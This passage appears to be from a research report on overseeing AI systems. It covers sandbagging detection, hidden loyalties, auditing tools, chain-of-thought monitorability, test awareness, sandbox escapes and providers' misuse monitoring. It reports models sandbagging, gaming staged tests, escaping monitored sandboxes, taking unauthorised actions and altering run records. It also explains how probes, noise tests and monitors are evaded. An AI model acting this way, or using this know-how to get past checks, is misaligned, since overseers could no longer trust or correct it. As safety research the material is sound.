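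The final tally was still only two out of five, because the team now cleared Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have changed the team's verdict.

The method also raised the scores of benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team kept accusing it, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Choosing the best of many trained versions also favours large gains, whether or not a model is hiding anything. The size of a gain also doesn't measure how much a model hid, since Oak's password unlocked only 13 points.

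Training can reveal hidden abilities that questions miss because it changes the model, and the theorem on exact imitation does not cover a model that changes. Cedar and the small Llama gave similar answers but had different parameters, so the same training made their answers diverge. Cedar still had the larger model's abilities, and the training only had to weaken its imitation of the small one. The small Llama would have had to acquire those abilities, which one example can seldom teach.

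A large gain shows that an ability was easy to elicit, but not why the model had failed to use it. A benign model may have misunderstood the answer format or used its tools badly. The reason matters for deciding whether to trust the model, but hardly matters for deciding how many safeguards it needs. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

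The training examples have to match the test closely. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those puzzles, gained almost nothing from training on other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help with either model.

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit. The researchers trained small models to fail maths problems only when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. Further training on 50 correct solutions without the marker did not improve accuracy on prompts with it, which went from 4% to 1%. In an earlier test with only 25 questions, adding the marker to the training examples raised accuracy by 20 points. An evaluator who trains on the exact test prompts would include such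 a marker even without noticing it. A trigger that the evaluator cannot reproduce would be harder to counter.

This kind of training also needs a correct solution to learn from, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, needs only a way to judge the results. But a model could fail so consistently that there is nothing to reward, or it could do well when it recognises training and fail again afterwards. Taylor and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their experiments with password-locked models did not test either.

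Another approach is to change a model's beliefs about its situation through training. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal and gave it a notice that high scores on the questions would count as a sign of danger. It sandbagged on 43% of the questions and often doubted the notice. After they trained it on invented documents that made the notice credible, it sandbagged on 96%. Without the notice, it never sandbagged, before or after the training. An increase like this is evidence of a hidden tendency, but the lack of an increase is only weak evidence against one, because the model may not have believed the documents.

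### Adding noise to the parameters

Evaluators can also change a model without showing it any correct answers. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to a model's parameters, starting with very small ones and gradually using larger ones. This noise normally makes a model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability, so the model's score rises for a while.

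The test divides the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. For models that were not sandbagging, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. For sandbagging models, it ranged from 1.18 to more than 10. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The evaluator needs permission to alter the parameters but does not have to read them, so a developer could offer the test without handing over the model.

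The method did much worse on the models from the UK game. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it afterwards, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. The spread around each average was larger than the difference between them. Earlier, models prompted to sandbag had typically reached a ratio of about 2. The results probably differed because most of the earlier successes involved prompts asking for wrong answers, while Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. Noise also raised some scores after the researchers had entered the password, so a rise may reflect ordinary underperformance rather than sandbagging.

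### The record of activation probes

Probes also did well at first on models instructed to misbehave, but later did much worse on models that had learned to. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* reports that deception probes consistently did very well on prompted sandbagging. A commenter objected that the probes might be detecting the instructions instead of the sandbagging.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this difference directly. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. Two kinds of probe scored 0.85 and 0.81 on models prompted to lie, but 0.52 and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which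 the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code behind a well-known earlier study of deception probes. The blue team had followed that study's approach. The study reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, but correcting the discrepancy lowered the figure to 73%.

A probe can also detect the wrong thing. Soopal and colleagues trained a probe that perfectly separated their sandbagging model from the original. But it also flagged 99% of the answers from models they had fine-tuned in a harmless way, so it had learned to detect fine-tuning. They then trained probes to tell sandbagging models from harmless fine-tuned ones. These worked within a single training run, but when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting values, the probes met the standard for only one of five new pairs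 of models. Using a wider variety of harmless models raised this to two of five.

Soopal and colleagues also show how fast an attacker can adapt to a known detector. Their text-based check compared features such as length and hedging phrases in a model's answers with and without the audit marker. At first it separated the two almost perfectly, mainly because "I think" appeared in 53 of 60 answers with the marker and in none without it. The researchers removed the phrase from the training data, shortened some others and retrained, which took minutes. The check then fell almost to chance, so its original result was almost no guide to how it would perform after two small edits. The check did not consider whether the answers were correct, which would have exposed the model at once, since the marker cut its accuracy from about 50% to 2%.

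### Secret loyalties

Training on a correct example reveals a hidden ability because the evaluator knows which ability to look for and can demonstrate it. A model with a hidden loyalty may do every test task properly, so there is no low score to raise, and the auditor doesn't know which behavior to demonstrate.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, only when the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. In new conversations that met both conditions, the models encouraged such acts about 70% of the time. When a different politician would benefit, they did so at most once in 100 conversations.

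The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew. They used both prepared questions and Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and grades them.

| What the auditor knew | Prepared questions that exposed the loyalty | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| That a hidden goal or loyalty might exist | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| What kind of user sets it off, but not whom it favours | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
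| Whom it favours, but not what sets it off | 0–17%, depending on method and model | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | 18% (medium-sized model) | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits |

The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because an auditor who knows everything comes close to asking for the behaviour. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such audits even before it had any loyalty training. Comparing politicians worked better. On the medium-sized model, prepared questions drew out the behaviour 18% of the time for the politician it was loyal to and 4–8% of the time for four others.

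An auditor can therefore check a specific suspicion but will struggle to work out what to suspect. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Some audits may also have failed because the loyal behaviour was inconsistent. It appeared less often with the automated auditor than in the researchers' own test conversations, even when the auditor knew exactly what to look for.

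The training data held a better trace. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how suspicious 100 random conversations from each set of training data were. When one in eight conversations came from the loyalty training, five of the seven that got the top rating were from it. When the share was one in 32, one of the three that got the top rating was. At one in eight, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 loyalty conversations, so the check probably missed most of them. Still, one confirmed example is enough to start an investigation. Normally the developer has this data but an outside auditor does not. A saboteur could also write training examples that look harmless.

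### Which auditing tools help

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 kinds of planted secret, ranging from constant flattery to a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each secret in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its secret, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

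With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. Three additional tools raised this substantially:

- letting the model continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- making it write the user's next message (53.2%)
- starting its answer with chosen words (51.6%)

These techniques helped only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

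The best tool depended on what the model was hiding. Chatting with the model was enough to find flattery, which appears in ordinary answers, and concern about animal welfare, which the investigator found in 60 of 64 runs. Petri's transcripts helped the investigator recognise models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, raising detection from 17 to 41 runs out of 64. But the transcripts distracted it from animal welfare, which it then found in only 37 runs. One model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. None of the tools that read activations helped the investigator find this bias, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

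White-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned their secret from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can sometimes interpret. With it, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 through chat. With two of the black-box tools, however, the investigator found it in 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average.

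On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than about two points. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, also limited the results. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. Haiku 4.5 is a small 2025 model, far from the strongest now available, and a better one might make better use of the same evidence.

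### Planted secrets and natural ones

A failure in these experiments shows that a method can miss at least one secret that somebody knew how to build, while a success shows that it works on that kind of secret. Neither result gives a detection rate for real models. The UK game and its practice round used ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate rates from these exercises.

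Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations and interpretability tools can sometimes identify what changed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours arising in ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model. A password lock may also be shallow enough for one example to break, whereas a model that sandbags to protect a goal might resist.

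Models deliberately trained to sandbag may also be unusually hard to find. The red team trained Cedar to underperform without having to think about it. A model without that training might have to work out when to fail and by how much, and a monitor could read that reasoning if the model wrote it down. The UK researchers also trained their sandbaggers to defeat the methods they expected the blue team to use, which would not happen if a model learned to sandbag by accident.

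Cooney and colleagues add that some models trained to lie may not be lying. A model that has learned to give a false answer may have come to believe it, or may produce it automatically, and in either case a lie detector has no lie to detect. One older model had learned to keep secret that its user was female, but on indirect questions it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. When a probe fails on such a model, it is hard to tell whether the probe is at fault.

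Given these arguments, training on one example would probably work less well on a model that resists than it did in the experiments. Reading Cedar's transcripts failed to catch it, but reading would probably work better on current models, which nobody is known to have trained to hide this way. Probes could do better or worse on natural secrets, and there are too few real cases to tell.

### Sandbagging that nobody asked for

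Several models have underperformed without being told to, though in settings that gave them a reason. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on maths problems but let it find a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its score fell, and adding noise to its parameters raised the score by half. When the note instead said that the model would not be deployed if it did badly, noise raised the score by only about 8%. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test in 2025, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

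Evidence of sandbagging without such a setup is lacking. UK AISI's research for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered more than 30 leading systems. It found that models could sandbag when prompted, but no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models for a related habit, behaving well only because someone might be watching, and found no sign of it. The models either refused to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. That result is fairly informative because the models' reasoning could be read. The lack of evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is less reassuring, because the UK game showed that a good sandbagger can pass for a weak model.

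The clearest case of concealed underperformance in a 2026 model was one its developer designed. In June, Anthropic disclosed in Claude Fable's system card that the model's performance would silently degrade if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibited. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* treats this as deliberately triggered sandbagging. A user who set off the classifier would have seen only worse answers, with no sign of whether Fable could have done better.

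## Experiments on reading a model's reasoning

A record of an action often doesn't show its purpose. If an AI agent transfers money out of its user's account, the bank record looks the same whether the user wanted the payment or a malicious website told the agent to make it. The agent's chain of thought may show which happened. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues describe an agent that wrote that it was sending money because a website had told it to. Other models stated their plans in phrases such as "Let's hack". The text comes before the action, so a monitor that reads it in time can block the action.

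METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tests how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. An agent worked on an assigned task while trying to complete a side task unnoticed, and another model tried to catch it. With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors that could read its reasoning had a catch rate more than 50 percentage points higher than monitors that couldn't. The difference was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. Monitors may also have caught Claude so often from its actions that the reasoning had little to add.

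*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) describes a broader set of tests from OpenAI, in which monitors also did better with the reasoning than with actions alone. In one kind of test, the monitor must work out from the reasoning whether a model cheated on a programming task. The leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

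Models that break rules do not always admit it in their reasoning. When UK AISI tested models on cybersecurity puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about whether one action would break the rules and then took a different forbidden action, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning mentioned the rules but treated exceptions to them as acceptable. A monitor that looks only for admissions of wrongdoing could easily miss both cases, so it has to compare the reasoning with the rules.

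### Why models write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's reasoning appears in text. The model has to write it out on hard tasks, and it tends to do so on easier tasks even when it doesn't need to.

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, which must write down some intermediate results to do a task that needs thousands of steps in sequence. A transformer produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one it passes numbers upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a word that the model has written and then reads. If a model has 100 layers and each does one step of a calculation, it can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes something. If it writes 1,000 words of reasoning, it can do up to 100,000.

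People may not always be able to understand a model's written reasoning. A model could give words private meanings or, in theory, use steganography to hide messages in ordinary sentences. But models learn language from human writing, and so far they have mostly used words in the ordinary way when they reason.

Training is another reason to expect a model's reasoning to be candid. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct results, which they can do without grading the reasoning. But final answers have to look helpful and harmless, so the reasoning may contain intentions that the answer conceals.

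On easier tasks, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a model is doing nothing harmful, because the model could have worked out the harmful part without writing it down. A monitor can still catch a model that writes down more than it needs to. Even on a hard task, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms always require difficult reasoning, but they think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

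In 2025 they described four developments that could make the reasoning less useful:

- Developers may rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results and may give a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.
- They may grade the reasoning itself, for example for brevity or inoffensive wording. The model then learns to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.
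- They may influence the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters often produce both reasoning and answers, so training the answers to look good can change both.
- They may adopt new designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything.

Grading the reasoning could also make models safer, because it lets developers correct bad reasoning directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this may be the right approach even if it makes models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues find this plausible but far from clear. They want developers to publish monitorability results for each model and to consider going back to an earlier version if monitorability falls during training. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the reasoning. Users who saw it could report problems, but companies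 would then have a motive to train it to look respectable.

### Solving problems without written steps

Researchers cannot yet directly measure how well a monitor would catch a future model that was trying to hide something, so they track two abilities that would make hiding easier. One is solving hard problems without writing down the steps, and the other is controlling what the written reasoning contains.

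UK AISI tests both before companies release their models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The institute tested silent problem-solving by having models answer maths problems without written working. It rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it, not by how long the model took. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond problems rated at about six minutes.

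*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test that used puzzles and other tasks as well as maths. The test measured the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. That length was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

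A long cyberattack differs from a 40-minute maths problem because it involves many stages and reactions to unexpected results, so an agent would probably still have to write a good deal during one. But many harmful decisions take much less thought. Deciding to leave a weakness in a login page may take a programming agent only a minute or two of human-equivalent reasoning, and a model like Astra could plausibly do that without writing any of it down.

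In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect the two abilities.

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers measure its success by *perplexity*, which is lower when the predictions are better. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The study found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes in architecture also helped.

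This is awkward for developers because pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, so they can hardly choose to avoid it as they can choose not to grade a model's reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and calls on all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to silent problem-solving in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

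### Controlling what the reasoning contains

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their written reasoning looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test, in a subject such as science or programming, with one instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase, avoiding a certain keyword or adding a given word to every sentence. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

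Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning on maths. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

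That conclusion assumes that writing in lowercase is related to hiding a plan. OpenAI acknowledged that its instructions were a stand-in, since the ideal test would use a model that really wanted to evade its monitor. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested the assumption on 12 models and found at least two separate kinds of control over reasoning. Models that were good at adding material to their reasoning also tended to be good at changing its style, with an average correlation of 0.61 among these tasks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Models that were good at leaving out one kind of material were usually good at leaving out another, with a correlation of 0.74. But models that were good at the first group of tasks tended to be slightly worse at the second, with an average correlation of −0.29 between the groups.

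Models with more control over additions and style were mostly easier to monitor, while models that were better at omission were often harder to monitor. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result makes sense because hiding a plan mostly means leaving it out. Averaging scores over all the instructions therefore combines a worrying skill with one that may be harmless. Van Deventer and colleagues also found that low scores on additions and style partly reflected a habit in how models begin their reasoning, and much of the apparent inability disappeared once the researchers worked around that habit.

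By November OpenAI's view had changed. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. This does not strictly contradict the March result, because a small model trained on maths is a poor guide to a leading model trained on many kinds of task. But the finding does undermine the hope that further training will keep control low. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

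UK AISI's December tests examined whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning, the more worrying kind of control. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. They were following explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Developers have also seen monitorability decline, according to 凤凰网科技. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant fall for GPT-6 Astra.

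Reading a model's reasoning seems likely to keep working longest on long, complicated tasks. Models are increasingly able to do short tasks without writing out their reasoning, or to keep incriminating content out of what they write, but they cannot yet do either when the task is very long. UK AISI likewise considers monitoring still useful where misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves.

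Further training may be able to reverse losses in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards *mutual information* between a model's reasoning and its final output, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to write reasoning that a monitor would approve. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had made less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on invented documents. It also made unsafe answers easier for monitors to predict in models whose reasoning had not been made less useful.

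These results are encouraging, but reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing why the model gives it. A model that recommends a supplier because it is biased toward that company can write "I'll recommend the second supplier" without mentioning the bias.

### Reasoning in internal states

A model with 100 layers can do more than 100 steps in a row without writing if its design lets it reuse those layers. In a *looped* transformer, the model's internal numbers, or activations, pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a word. With ten passes, the model from the earlier example could do 1,000 steps in a row before it wrote anything. Other designs feed the activations back in as the model's next input, in place of a word. Researchers call both kinds of reasoning *latent reasoning*. According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer,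 which would help explain its results on problems when it doesn't write out steps.

If latent reasoning entirely replaced written reasoning, overseers would lose the occasional confession, and monitors could no longer read a model's stated intention before it acts. Researchers would lose early signs of a bad goal in models that have not yet acted on it. They would also lose a simple check on their own tests, because written reasoning often shows when a model failed through a software fault, recalled the answer from training, or identified the situation as artificial.

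Agents' memory could become harder to read in the same way. Agents today keep notes and send each other messages in text, which is why investigators could read the agents' improvised message board after the Hugging Face attack. Taylor warns that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their parameters between sessions. Investigators would then have to interpret those numbers or parameter changes to learn what an agent had remembered or passed on.

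If models switched from written to latent reasoning, their activations would still exist, but operators rarely save them, and probes have performed poorly on models that learned to deceive through training. A partial switch would do less damage, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that designs combining latent and written reasoning might keep some of the reasoning visible. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on legal and political grounds that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

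### Models that suspect a test

Reading the reasoning is also the easiest way to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

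The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also suspects a test during real work. If it is suspicious just as often there, and behaves well whenever it is suspicious, it will behave well nearly all the time. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the tests mostly show how it behaves when suspicious, which it rarely is in real use.

The remaining 4% of test runs are therefore valuable. Suppose a model misbehaves when, and only when, it doesn't suspect a test. By the earlier arithmetic for rare triggers, 74 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one in which the model doesn't suspect a test. This works only if the model writes its suspicions down, because a model that can recognise a test without saying so may appear unsuspecting when it isn't.

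A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a notice that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the notice and 53% with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The comparison used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also scored close to zero for cheating on almost every staged test in a larger collection. It then cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading, so the staged tests had made it look more honest than it was.

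Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from near zero to close to the level of American models within a few months. Neo Research conducted the research, which covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. However, Haroen and colleagues' tests of open-weight models showed that awareness alone does not prove deception.

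OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored, which can leave a monitor with less evidence. The company's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs, but METR found no evidence that they had altered the recorded reasoning.

### Where experts disagree

UK AISI had expected much of this. For its May 2026 study, Taylor and four co-authors interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities. They examined four sources of evidence for overseers: a model's behaviour, its reasoning text, its internal computations and its memory. They also considered training models to be honest, which affects several of these.

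The study describes more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and rates the likelihood and severity of each. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. At the highest severity, a source of evidence would be substantially compromised with no clear replacement. The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers are uncertain about each problem but more confident that oversight as a whole will weaken if nobody intervenes.

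Taylor's personal view in May was fairly positive. Taylor wrote that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, either through their reasoning or because they admit it. Problems that a model doesn't know about, such as a backdoor or the most difficult cases of sandbagging, are much harder to catch, and reading the model's reasoning helps little because the model can't reveal them.

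The experts disagreed on four questions, and other research gives some support to each side.

One open question was whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. Latent reasoning lets a model do more before it writes anything, which makes it commercially attractive, and Astra may already use a form of it. But text still works well as a memory for long tasks, and the leading models that UK AISI tested in December still wrote out reasoning.

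They also disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much this would matter. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so a model could learn to think in terms that no human word describes, and a monitor would then misread its reasoning. The counterargument is that models start from human language and strongly tend to keep using it as people do.

*Honeypots*, staged opportunities to misbehave, let researchers look for rare misbehaviour without anyone getting hurt, but their value was also disputed. Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same whether or not it knew about the test, which supports taking such results seriously. Fable 5.2 supports the sceptics, because its behaviour depended heavily on whether it knew.

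The last disagreement was over whether the effects of training models to be honest or easy to monitor would carry over to real use. Many experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight. Bakker and Anwar's results on undamaged models are consistent with that view. But a model could recognise the training and behave well only while it lasts. Bakker and Anwar's three damaged models don't test this, because the researchers chose the damage and knew what they were trying to repair.

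### What actions alone reveal

If a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, monitors can still watch what it does. Taylor calls this a floor for oversight, which works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test, and these alone were enough to start an investigation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. UK AISI also reports that in a different test, an agent trying to cheat set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

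Such alerts have become less reliable against the newest models. In one of the December experiments, models tried to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

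The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so this is not an estimate of how often the released model would escape. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. Strong isolation helps a monitor by blocking some escapes outright and forcing the rest to involve more conspicuous steps.

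Monitoring actions is much harder when the acts look innocent to anyone who doesn't know their purpose. An agent cleaning a dataset deletes 200 records it describes as duplicates. A programming agent chooses an older software component with a security flaw. A research agent reports after two attempts that a promising idea doesn't work. Honest agents also do these things, sometimes by mistake, so the motive may show only in the reasoning, if the model has written it down. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

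Reviewers can sometimes detect such acts when they are repeated, even without reading any reasoning. For example, if nearly all the deleted records contradict one company's claims, a reviewer who compares many deletions and thinks to check for that pattern can find it. This doesn't work for a single act, because the reviewer has no others to compare it with.

A monitor's quality matters more when it can't read the agent's reasoning. In METR's experiments without access to reasoning, an agent's chance of getting its side task past the monitor appeared to depend on how long a task the agent could handle compared with the monitor. A company that uses a small, cheap model to watch its most capable agent should therefore expect the monitor to miss more.

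## What providers see in their own records

People who misuse a hosted model have to tell it what they want, so the provider usually has their request in plain words. The provider then has to find that request among millions of innocent ones and work out what the person meant by it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long the police usually take to reach a certain school. The person could be a worried parent, a novelist or someone planning an attack.

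A request reaches the provider through an account, which typically includes an email address or phone number, an internet address and perhaps payment details. The provider also logs the time, the prompt and the model's answer. But the account can point to the wrong person. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models, describes a hacker who targeted European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call a model. The hacker's software switched between keys, which mixed the attacks in with the key owners' ordinary traffic.

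Automated systems check the request next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several, including blocklists, reasoning models and classifiers that label text as threatening or harmless, for example. Another method, hash-matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also looks for patterns across long conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may be harmful in light of earlier ones. Some classifiers can stop the model from answering.

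If one of these systems flags the school question, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation. An earlier message about a grudge against a teacher would matter far more than the question itself. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

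OpenAI's description of this process gives no time limits for keeping these records. In 2025 the company normally kept its abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. Anthropic's consumer policy that year allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic could therefore still have a score years after deleting the conversation needed to check it.

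Police normally see these records only if they ask for them. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2025), in force since January 2026, allows disclosure only under valid legal process or when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. DW reported that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

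O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system detected the killer's account in June 2025. Reviewers considered referring it to the police but only banned it, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public.

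For the first account, the detector worked and people read the result, so the outcome depended on OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

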